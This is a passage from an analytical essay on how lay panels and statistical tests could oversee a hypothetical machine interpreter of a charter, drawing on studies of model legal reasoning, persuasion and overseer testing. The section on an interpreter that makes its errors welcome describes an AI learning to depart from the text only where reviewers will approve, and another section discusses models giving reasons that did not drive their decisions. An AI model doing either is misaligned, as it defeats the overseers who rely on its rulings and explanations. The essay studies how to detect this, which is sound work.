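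Patel and colleagues found that the models' answers were somewhat closer to those of men, white people, older people and people with degrees. Officials could ask a model to play a wider range of people, but *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) suggests that simulated discussion would not restore the missing disagreement. The task was a reasoning problem, so the size of the effect may differ in a dispute about a word.

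Models may be better at recovering what drafters wrote than at imitating ordinary readers. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), researchers removed terms from contracts and asked models and people to predict them from the rest of the document. The models were right 88% of the time and experienced lawyers 59%, while law students barely did better than lay people. The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and a third from the contract's own language. This skill is useful for a standard contract but would be less reliable for a charter whose founders deliberately departed from common practice, because the model would tend to fill gaps with what most founders write.

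### Machine judges and the letter of the law

Readers in earlier experiments often let their opinion of a person affect their judgment of whether he had broken a rule. Some AI systems seem less prone to this. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The materials varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, while the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like the judges, but none worked.

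Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in about 50,000 decisions by three models, by lay people and by legal professionals. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to do justice ignored the legal rules, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat less rigid.

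This rigidity could help a model that checks fidelity, since whether the detained man is likeable doesn't affect what "hearing" conveyed eighty years ago. But GPT-4o was following precedent, and under the charter most precedents would be the interpreter's own rulings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes training a model on past cases to check whether a judge's new decision plausibly extends them. Such a check would approve a ruling that repeated one of the interpreter's old errors.

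Models also differ in how they apply a rule. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models on Korean customer-support conversations. In 36 cases, the customer had indirectly mentioned a situation covered by an exception. The share of verdicts that followed the literal reading ranged from 43% to 92% depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read more literally when the rules were in Korean than when they were in English. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse found that people usually interpret a rule's words in light of its setting, so a panel might object to a literal ruling that one model would approve and another reject. If officials replaced the panel with a model, their choice of model would therefore matter.

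In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked ordinary people about the fairness of legal proceedings before human and AI judges. People rated the human proceedings as fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. The researchers described a session before a machine as a "hearing", but they asked about fairness and did not test whether people thought the word fitted. The results are evidence about acceptability, and they suggest that an interpreter could make its rulings more acceptable by explaining them better, without making them more faithful.

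### Charters that developers write for AI systems

AI developers already write documents that resemble charters, though mostly to govern their own systems. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, the company says it wrote the document with Claude as the primary audience. Where the text needs interpreting, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the document the most coherent version of itself. Claude should base this judgment on the text, Anthropic's explanations and its views about particular cases, and Claude's own understanding of the company's broader intentions.

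An originalist who looks for public meaning would reject part of that method because it gives weight to what the authors intended. The method is closer to what most people in Drakeman's survey wanted from the Supreme Court. Anthropic expects to revise the document, so it lacks the charter's permanence, although each version could have a meaning fixed when it was written.

The statement about audience matters more for lay review. Solum's argument that the US Constitution has a public meaning depends on its drafters having written for the public. If Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude, the same reasoning implies that its meaning depends on how Claude would understand it, and a lay panel would be judging a text written mainly for another reader. Anthropic could rely on anything it expected Claude to know, including facts that few panellists have come across.

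Claude's interpretation of the text is not necessarily correct, because even the intended audience can misread a text. A farmer in 1788 who misread a clause did not change its meaning. Claude's reading is also less independent than the farmer's, because Anthropic both wrote the text and trained Claude on it. Human readers' interpretations also carry some weight, since Anthropic published the document in ordinary English and people outside the company use it to judge how Claude behaves.

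A developer can store the model that first read its charter and question it decades later, as Finnveden and colleagues proposed. This is an advantage for the machine reader, since we can no longer question the original readers of 1788, but the developer would have shaped the stored model's understanding.

The invented charter addresses both the machine interpreter, which has to apply the hearing clause, and the people the clause protects, who need to know what the government owes them if it detains them. The argument from audience therefore supports listening to both. If the founders meant one audience to prevail, they should have said so in the charter, because otherwise the interpreter could claim that its own reading should prevail.

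In a project called collective alignment, reported in August 2025, OpenAI asked about a thousand people from a range of countries to rank possible responses to difficult requests. It compared their rankings with the responses that best fit the Model Spec, its document describing how its models should behave. The two mostly matched, and OpenAI changed the document in some of the places where they did not.

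The project measured approval. People ranked responses by preference, and a person can dislike a response that follows the Model Spec exactly. OpenAI's reaction to the disagreements is consistent with measuring approval, since public dislike of a rule gives a company a reason to change it. A study of fidelity would have kept the document fixed, shown people the relevant passage and asked which response followed it. If most people then disagreed with OpenAI, the company would have had to consider whether it had misread the passage or written it badly.

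### Whether the interpreter can influence its reviewers

A lay panel is supposed to be independent of the machine, but the panellists usually read its explanation before they vote, and that explanation could persuade them. In experiments reported in *Science* in 2025 by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models. The models changed people's opinions, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. Those conversations were about political issues, and people may be harder to persuade about the meaning of a word they use every day. But a panellist who has never considered whether a machine can hold a hearing may have no firm view on the question.

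In an April 2026 lecture covered in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner argued that AI systems give plausible legal reasons that may not be the basis for their decisions. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Its audit changed the legal authorities behind a question to see whether a model's verdict depended on them. Models often named an authority without depending on it to the same extent, and neither a larger model nor one built for legal reasoning closed the gap. A panel could therefore approve a ruling because of a convincing historical source that had no effect on the machine's decision.

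Human judges also leave out their real reasons, as Rutledge did in *Everson*, but officials can rerun a machine with the source removed. If the ruling stays the same, they can tell the panel that the source did not matter. They could also ask panellists about the word before and after showing them the explanation, and count how many changed their minds to measure how much of the final verdict came from the interpreter.

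Ordinary readers cannot check a machine's reading of a word if the machine changed what they mean by that word years earlier. The best evidence that AI systems can influence ordinary speech concerns how often people use certain words. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues studied recordings of academic talks and podcasts from before and after the release of ChatGPT. They found that within about two years speakers began to use words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", noticeably more often, though nobody was obliged to follow its example. But people who say "delve" more often still mean the same thing by it. The study therefore makes it more plausible that a machine could change what a constitutional word such as "hearing" covers, but it does not show that this has happened.

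An interpreter whose rulings bind everyone would have more influence over a legal word than a chatbot has over "delve". Officials could watch for this influence by asking a new sample of people the same questions about "hearing" every few years. If the answers moved towards the machine's reading after each major ruling, later panels would be weaker evidence of the original meaning. Replacing the panellists with an up-to-date language model would not solve the problem, because its training text would come largely from people who had lived under those rulings.

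### Models trained only on old texts

A model trained without any later text might avoid this problem. In late 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich and the University of Cologne described Ranke-4B, a family of small language models trained from scratch on historical writing. Each model is trained only on text published up to a cut-off date, and the earliest cut-off is 1913. Such a model could not have learned the modern sense of "domestic violence", which spread after 1980. Researchers can also ask it questions that nobody asked people at the time.

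Such a model could go further than a search of old documents. The texts from the charter's first year might never mention a hearing before a machine, but a model trained on that year's language could be given a description of one and asked whether the word "hearing" fits. This resembles Lawson and Granger's idea of informing the founding public about a new technology. The description would have to use vocabulary from the model's training data, and whoever wrote it could influence the answer, as with a human panel.

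A period model has the same gaps as the writing it was trained on. If most of the surviving writing comes from educated men, the model will mostly have learned how educated men wrote. There may also be too little surviving writing to train on. The Ranke models learned from about 80 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, while the founding-era collection that Lee and Phillips searched contains about 150 million words. Developers also have to teach a model to answer questions, and if they use modern examples, the model may pick up modern usage.

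The hardest problem with a period model is checking its answers. Researchers could start by training a model only on today's writing and comparing its answers with those of people today, following Tobia's reasoning about dictionaries and text collections. Studies of current models suggest that its answers would vary too little. If a period model had the same flaw, it might give only one meaning for a clause like "equal protection of the laws", even though Fallon thinks the first readers disagreed about what that clause meant.

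Founders who surveyed their contemporaries about each clause could keep some of the answers out of the training archive, so that later officials could test a period model against them. If the model reproduced those answers, including how far people had disagreed, officials would have some reason to trust it on questions that nobody had thought to ask.

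## A probability model of what a panel's verdict shows

A period model that reproduced the founders' survey answers would earn some trust on other questions, and a lay panel could earn trust in a similar way. How much a panel's verdict should change anyone's mind depends on how often the panel approves faithful rulings and how often it approves unfaithful ones. If it approves 90% of both, its approval is no evidence that a ruling is faithful.

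The likelihood ratio compares the two rates by dividing the probability of some evidence if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example from a child abuse case, in which a prosecutor offered evidence that a child rocked back and forth and that only 3% of children who have not suffered abuse do so. The strength of this evidence also depends on how many abused children rock. If that figure is also 3%, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the rocking is no evidence of abuse.

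Bayes' theorem describes how evidence changes a belief. In its simplest form, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A claim with an 80% chance of being true has odds of 4 to 1. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds to 8 to 1, which is a chance of about 89%.

### An example with invented figures

All the figures here are invented. Suppose that, based on the machine interpreter's record alone, any new ruling has an 80% chance of being faithful. A ruling is welcome if the panel likes its outcome, whatever the charter says. In several experiments, people's verdicts were influenced by whether they approved of the outcome, but the text still mattered. So suppose that both fidelity and welcomeness affect how often this panel says yes. It says yes to 90% of faithful rulings that are welcome and 50% of those that are unwelcome. For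 unfaithful rulings, the figures are 70% and 15%. Suppose also, for now, that faithful and unfaithful rulings are equally likely to be welcome.

| Panel's verdict | How often, if the ruling is faithful | How often, if it is unfaithful | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the ruling is faithful, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a welcome ruling | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 84% |
| Approves an unwelcome ruling | 50% | 15% | 3.33 | 93% |
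| Rejects a welcome ruling | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 57% |
| Rejects an unwelcome ruling | 50% | 85% | 0.59 | 70% |

In the first row, dividing 90 by 70 gives 1.29, which raises the odds from 4 to 1 (80%) to 5.14 to 1 (about 84%). If the panellists are comfortable with machine hearings and think the detained man is dangerous, officials learn little from their approval. The same approval from panellists who would have liked the man to go free is much better evidence.

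A verdict is most informative when it goes against the panel's preferences. If the panel approves a ruling it dislikes, the odds that the ruling is faithful are multiplied by more than three, and if it rejects a ruling it likes, they are divided by three. A verdict that matches the panel's preferences changes the odds by a factor of less than two.

The difference could affect whether officials enforce a ruling. Suppose they think enforcing an unfaithful ruling would be nine times as bad as setting aside a faithful one. They should then enforce a ruling only if they are at least 90% sure it is faithful, by the same reasoning some legal scholars use to set a threshold for criminal convictions. Only approval of an unwelcome ruling would make them that sure.

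Even the panel's most informative verdicts are weaker than some courtroom evidence. In a Minnesota paternity case from 1983, an expert testified that a random man had a 1 in 1,121 chance of matching the child's genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates that such a match would raise a 1% chance of paternity to about 92%. Approval of an unwelcome ruling would raise a 1% chance of fidelity to about 3%. The panel's verdict cannot correct a badly mistaken starting figure, so officials should repeat the calculation with several starting figures. If they began at 50%, approval of an unwelcome ruling would raise the chance of fidelity to 77%, and approval of a welcome one would raise it to only 56%.

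Political scientists have made a similar argument about advisers. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) draws on a model from Calvert's *The value of biased information* (1985) to argue that an adviser with a known bias can be more useful than a neutral one, because a recommendation against the bias alerts a leader to a bad policy. Voters seem to reason this way about newspapers. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang (2008) found that an endorsement of a Democratic candidate influenced voters less if it came from a left-leaning newspaper. They estimated that *The New York Times* had a 10% chance of endorsing George W. Bush in 2000, according to Nieman Lab (2008), and its endorsement of Al Gore had minimal impact. *The Denver Post* was among the most persuasive because it endorsed Gore when Bush had seemed the likelier choice. These results show that people discount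 predictable advice, but cannot show that the surprising endorsements were right.

A surprising verdict is informative only if the panellists still read the charter when they dislike the outcome. Suppose they rejected 95% of unwelcome rulings on sight and approved the other 5% through carelessness. An approval would then be surprising, but it would be equally likely for faithful and unfaithful rulings, so it would not be evidence of fidelity.

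Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by distinguishing a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell sound work from flawed work, from her criterion, which is how much evidence of a flaw she needs before she rejects something. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who supervise AI. In the invented example, an unwelcome outcome makes panellists quicker to reject and also slightly better at telling the two kinds of ruling apart. If their sensitivity stayed the same and they still approved half of the faithful unwelcome rulings, the theory's standard model implies that approval of an unwelcome ruling would raise the probability that it is faithful from 80% to about 90%, instead of to 93%. Most of the effect therefore comes from the stricter criterion.

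### An interpreter that makes its errors welcome

The example assumed that unfaithful rulings were no more likely than faithful ones to please the panel. That might not hold for a machine interpreter, which could learn from past verdicts which outcomes panellists like and depart from the charter only where they would be pleased. This could happen without a plan to deceive anyone, because developers who trained it on the panel's approval would correct unfaithful rulings only when the panel disliked them.

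Suppose that 70% of faithful rulings are welcome, and that officials see only the panel's verdict and don't know whether it liked the outcome. The panel then approves 78% of faithful rulings. If 70% of unfaithful rulings are also welcome, the panel approves about 54% of them. Its approval then raises the chance that a ruling is faithful from 80% to about 85%. If the interpreter makes every unfaithful ruling welcome, the panel approves 70% of them. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.11, and approval raises the chance of fidelity only from 80% to about 82%.

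The probabilities would be different for officials who do know which rulings are welcome. Every unwelcome ruling would be faithful, so the panel's verdict on those would add nothing. All the unfaithful rulings would be among the welcome ones, so a welcome ruling would have only a 74% chance of being faithful before the panel voted. Approval would raise this to 78%, still below the 80% for rulings in general. Officials who relied on the earlier table would put the chance at 84%.

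A panel is therefore less useful against an interpreter that adapts to it than against one that makes mistakes at random. Officials could look for adaptation by checking whether the interpreter's rulings have become more popular without any new evidence about the charter. Rising popularity would only be a warning sign, since people may have grown to like what the charter requires.

### Whether a larger panel would help

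The model so far treats the panel as a single reviewer with fixed rates of approval. Adding members would be a natural way to improve the panel, and a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 seems to support this. The theorem assumes that a group votes on a question with one correct answer, that each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that whether one member is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. Under those assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

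The majority's accuracy improves quickly as the panel grows. If each member is right only 60% of the time, a majority of 101 members is right about 98% of the time. Different members make different mistakes, so in a panel that large, the members who are wrong are seldom a majority.

The independence assumption is the weak one. A secret ballot prevents members from copying one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that their votes can still be wrong together because they have common causes. Its examples include misleading evidence that everyone has seen, a hot courtroom and a shared language. Shared language matters most here, because linguistic drift misleads everyone who speaks the modern version.

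Suppose that drift affects a fifth of the clauses the panel reviews, and that each member is right 40% of the time on those and 60% of the time on the rest. A majority of 101 members is then right about 2% of the time on the drifted clauses and about 79% of the time overall. A larger panel could not exceed 80%, because adding members makes the panel more likely to be wrong on the drifted fifth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general theorem with the same result, in which the facts that members share limit the accuracy of a very large group.

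The problem is not visible from the members' average accuracy alone. That average is 56%, and a panel of 101 independent members with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 89% of the time, approaching 100% as the panel grew. Measuring how often members make the same mistakes might not reveal the problem either, since in this example the correlation between two members' being right is less than 0.03, where 0 would mean no relation.

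*Odds Law* (2026) shows that common causes put a ceiling on a majority's accuracy if and only if they can push its members below an even chance of being right. If drift had reduced each member's chance to 51% instead of 40%, a large enough panel would still have been right nearly every time. Correlation still slows the improvement as the panel grows. At a correlation of 0.1, the share of votes on each side in a panel of a thousand varies about as much as it would among ten independent voters.

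#### What a large majority shows

The size of a majority may not warn officials about mistakes that voters share. When voters err independently, though, a larger majority is stronger evidence that the verdict is right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but only about 85% of the time when they split eight to six.

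Drift makes a big margin much less reassuring. Suppose 61 of the 101 panellists call a ruling faithful and 40 disagree. If they were independent and each right 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be about 5,000. In the example with drift it is about 4, because a panel misled by a drifted word is just as likely to split 61 to 40. A bigger margin would barely help, since the ratio cannot exceed 4.

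Anyone who treats each panellist's vote as independent evidence about a drifted word repeats a mistake made in the British murder trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died within about two years of each other. A paediatrician testified that a family like hers had a 1 in 8,543 chance of losing a child to sudden infant death syndrome, and he squared that figure to get 1 in 73 million for both deaths. Squaring it assumed that the deaths were independent, but something in a family's genes or surroundings could put both children at risk, so a second death was probably more likely after the first. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later reversed the conviction.

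Unanimity can even count against a ruling. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that unanimous approval may be weaker evidence of quality if voters' errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones. In an invented example, each member of a panel of twelve independently approves a faithful ruling 80% of the time, so all twelve approve only about 7% of faithful rulings. Members usually reject unfaithful rulings, but in a fifth of them a word whose meaning has drifted makes the ruling look obviously right to everyone, so all twelve approve at least 20% of unfaithful rulings. If 80% of all rulings are faithful, a unanimous vote lowers the chance that a ruling is faithful from 80% to about 58%. A vote of nine to three would be far better evidence of fidelity. This result assumes that few faithful rulings look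 obviously right to everyone. If many did, as might happen with clauses like the one giving each state two senators, unanimity would again be good evidence of fidelity.

Replacing people with AI systems would not remove shared errors. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and computer code, and found that even models from different families tended to make mistakes on the same cases. If each model is right 80% of the time, the correlations they measured imply that combining the votes of an unlimited number of models would still leave an error rate between 21% and 90% of a single model's. These figures describe AI systems, and the correlations among human panellists may differ.

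In the drift example, officials would gain more from finding the drifted clauses than from recruiting a thousand more panellists. If historians could identify those clauses, a fifth of the total, and remove them from the panel's workload, the 101-member panel would be right about 98% of the time on the rest.

### Tests that would estimate the real figures

Before using this model, officials would need to replace the invented figures with measurements. The most direct test would be to plant rulings known to be faithful or unfaithful among the real ones and count how many of each the panel approves. Researchers already test reviewers of AI output this way. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They objected to 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If 80% of the outputs were correct, an expert's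 objection would lower the chance that a particular one was correct to about 48%, and no objection would raise it to about 87%.

A test of reviewers needs sound passages as well as planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and found that the best AI reviewer caught 71. He did not measure how often the reviewers objected to sound passages, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from his results. A reviewer that objected to everything would have caught all 100. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that an AI overseer may catch more errors because it recognizes them better or because it objects more readily, and that a single accuracy score does not distinguish the two.

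The planted rulings should also resemble the mistakes a machine interpreter might make. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest. Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, all of which he had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A panel might similarly spot a ruling that contradicts the charter but miss one that leaves out an inconvenient clause. If the interpreter adapts to its reviewers, its errors will be harder to catch than a random sample of planted ones.

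A second test would give some panels a ruling about a sympathetic detainee and others the same ruling about an unsympathetic one, so that the outcome is welcome in one version and unwelcome in the other. The reading of "hearing" is the same in both versions, so officials could use real disputed rulings without knowing whether they were faithful. In the invented example, this test would show the 40-point difference in approval between welcome and unwelcome faithful rulings. Measuring the difference between faithful and unfaithful rulings would still require planted ones. If officials wrote both versions of each planted ruling, they could measure all four approval rates at once.

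Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran an experiment of this kind. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, they showed more than 1,300 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade, either too harsh or too lenient. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. The teachers corrected lenient grades at similar rates in both cases, but were less likely to correct a harsh grade if they thought it came from AI. A test with only lenient grades would have missed this difference. The charter's officials should therefore plant errors that favour the government as well as errors that favour the detainee, and tell some panels that a human judge wrote the ruling.

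To tell which row of the table applies, officials would also need to know whether each real ruling is welcome. They could learn this by asking separate questions about meaning and approval. Ideally, a different sample of people would answer the approval question after reading about the outcome but not the clause or the machine's reasons, so that their answers would not depend on what they thought the charter required.

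This testing would be expensive. With 100 planted rulings of each kind, a measured approval rate of 15% would have a margin of error of about seven points. If the other figures were exact, the chance that an approved unwelcome ruling was faithful would then be between about 90% and 96%. That may be precise enough, but covering all four kinds takes 400 planted rulings, and officials would have to repeat the work as the language and the interpreter changed. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) similarly conclude that testing the human overseers European law requires for some AI systems can show whether they catch errors, but that it needs a lot of resources and the results may not carry over to a different setting.

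They also need an answer key. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, supports testing overseers where workable benchmarks exist, but warns that testing can create an illusion of certainty where people disagree about what a good outcome is. Officials could label some planted rulings confidently. A ruling that let a state have three senators would be unfaithful. On Solum's account, a ruling that measured the Seventh Amendment's twenty dollars in modern banknotes would be unfaithful too. For a new charter, officials could use survey answers that the founders had set aside. But if Fallon is right about a clause, there is no correct answer for the panel to find.

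The clauses with secure answers are also likely to be easier than the ones that reach a panel, so the tests would probably make the panel look better than it is. Unnoticed drift would be a worse problem, because the people who write the planted rulings speak the same modern language as the panel. They would label an unfaithful ruling as faithful, the panel would agree, and the test would count the panel's answer as correct.
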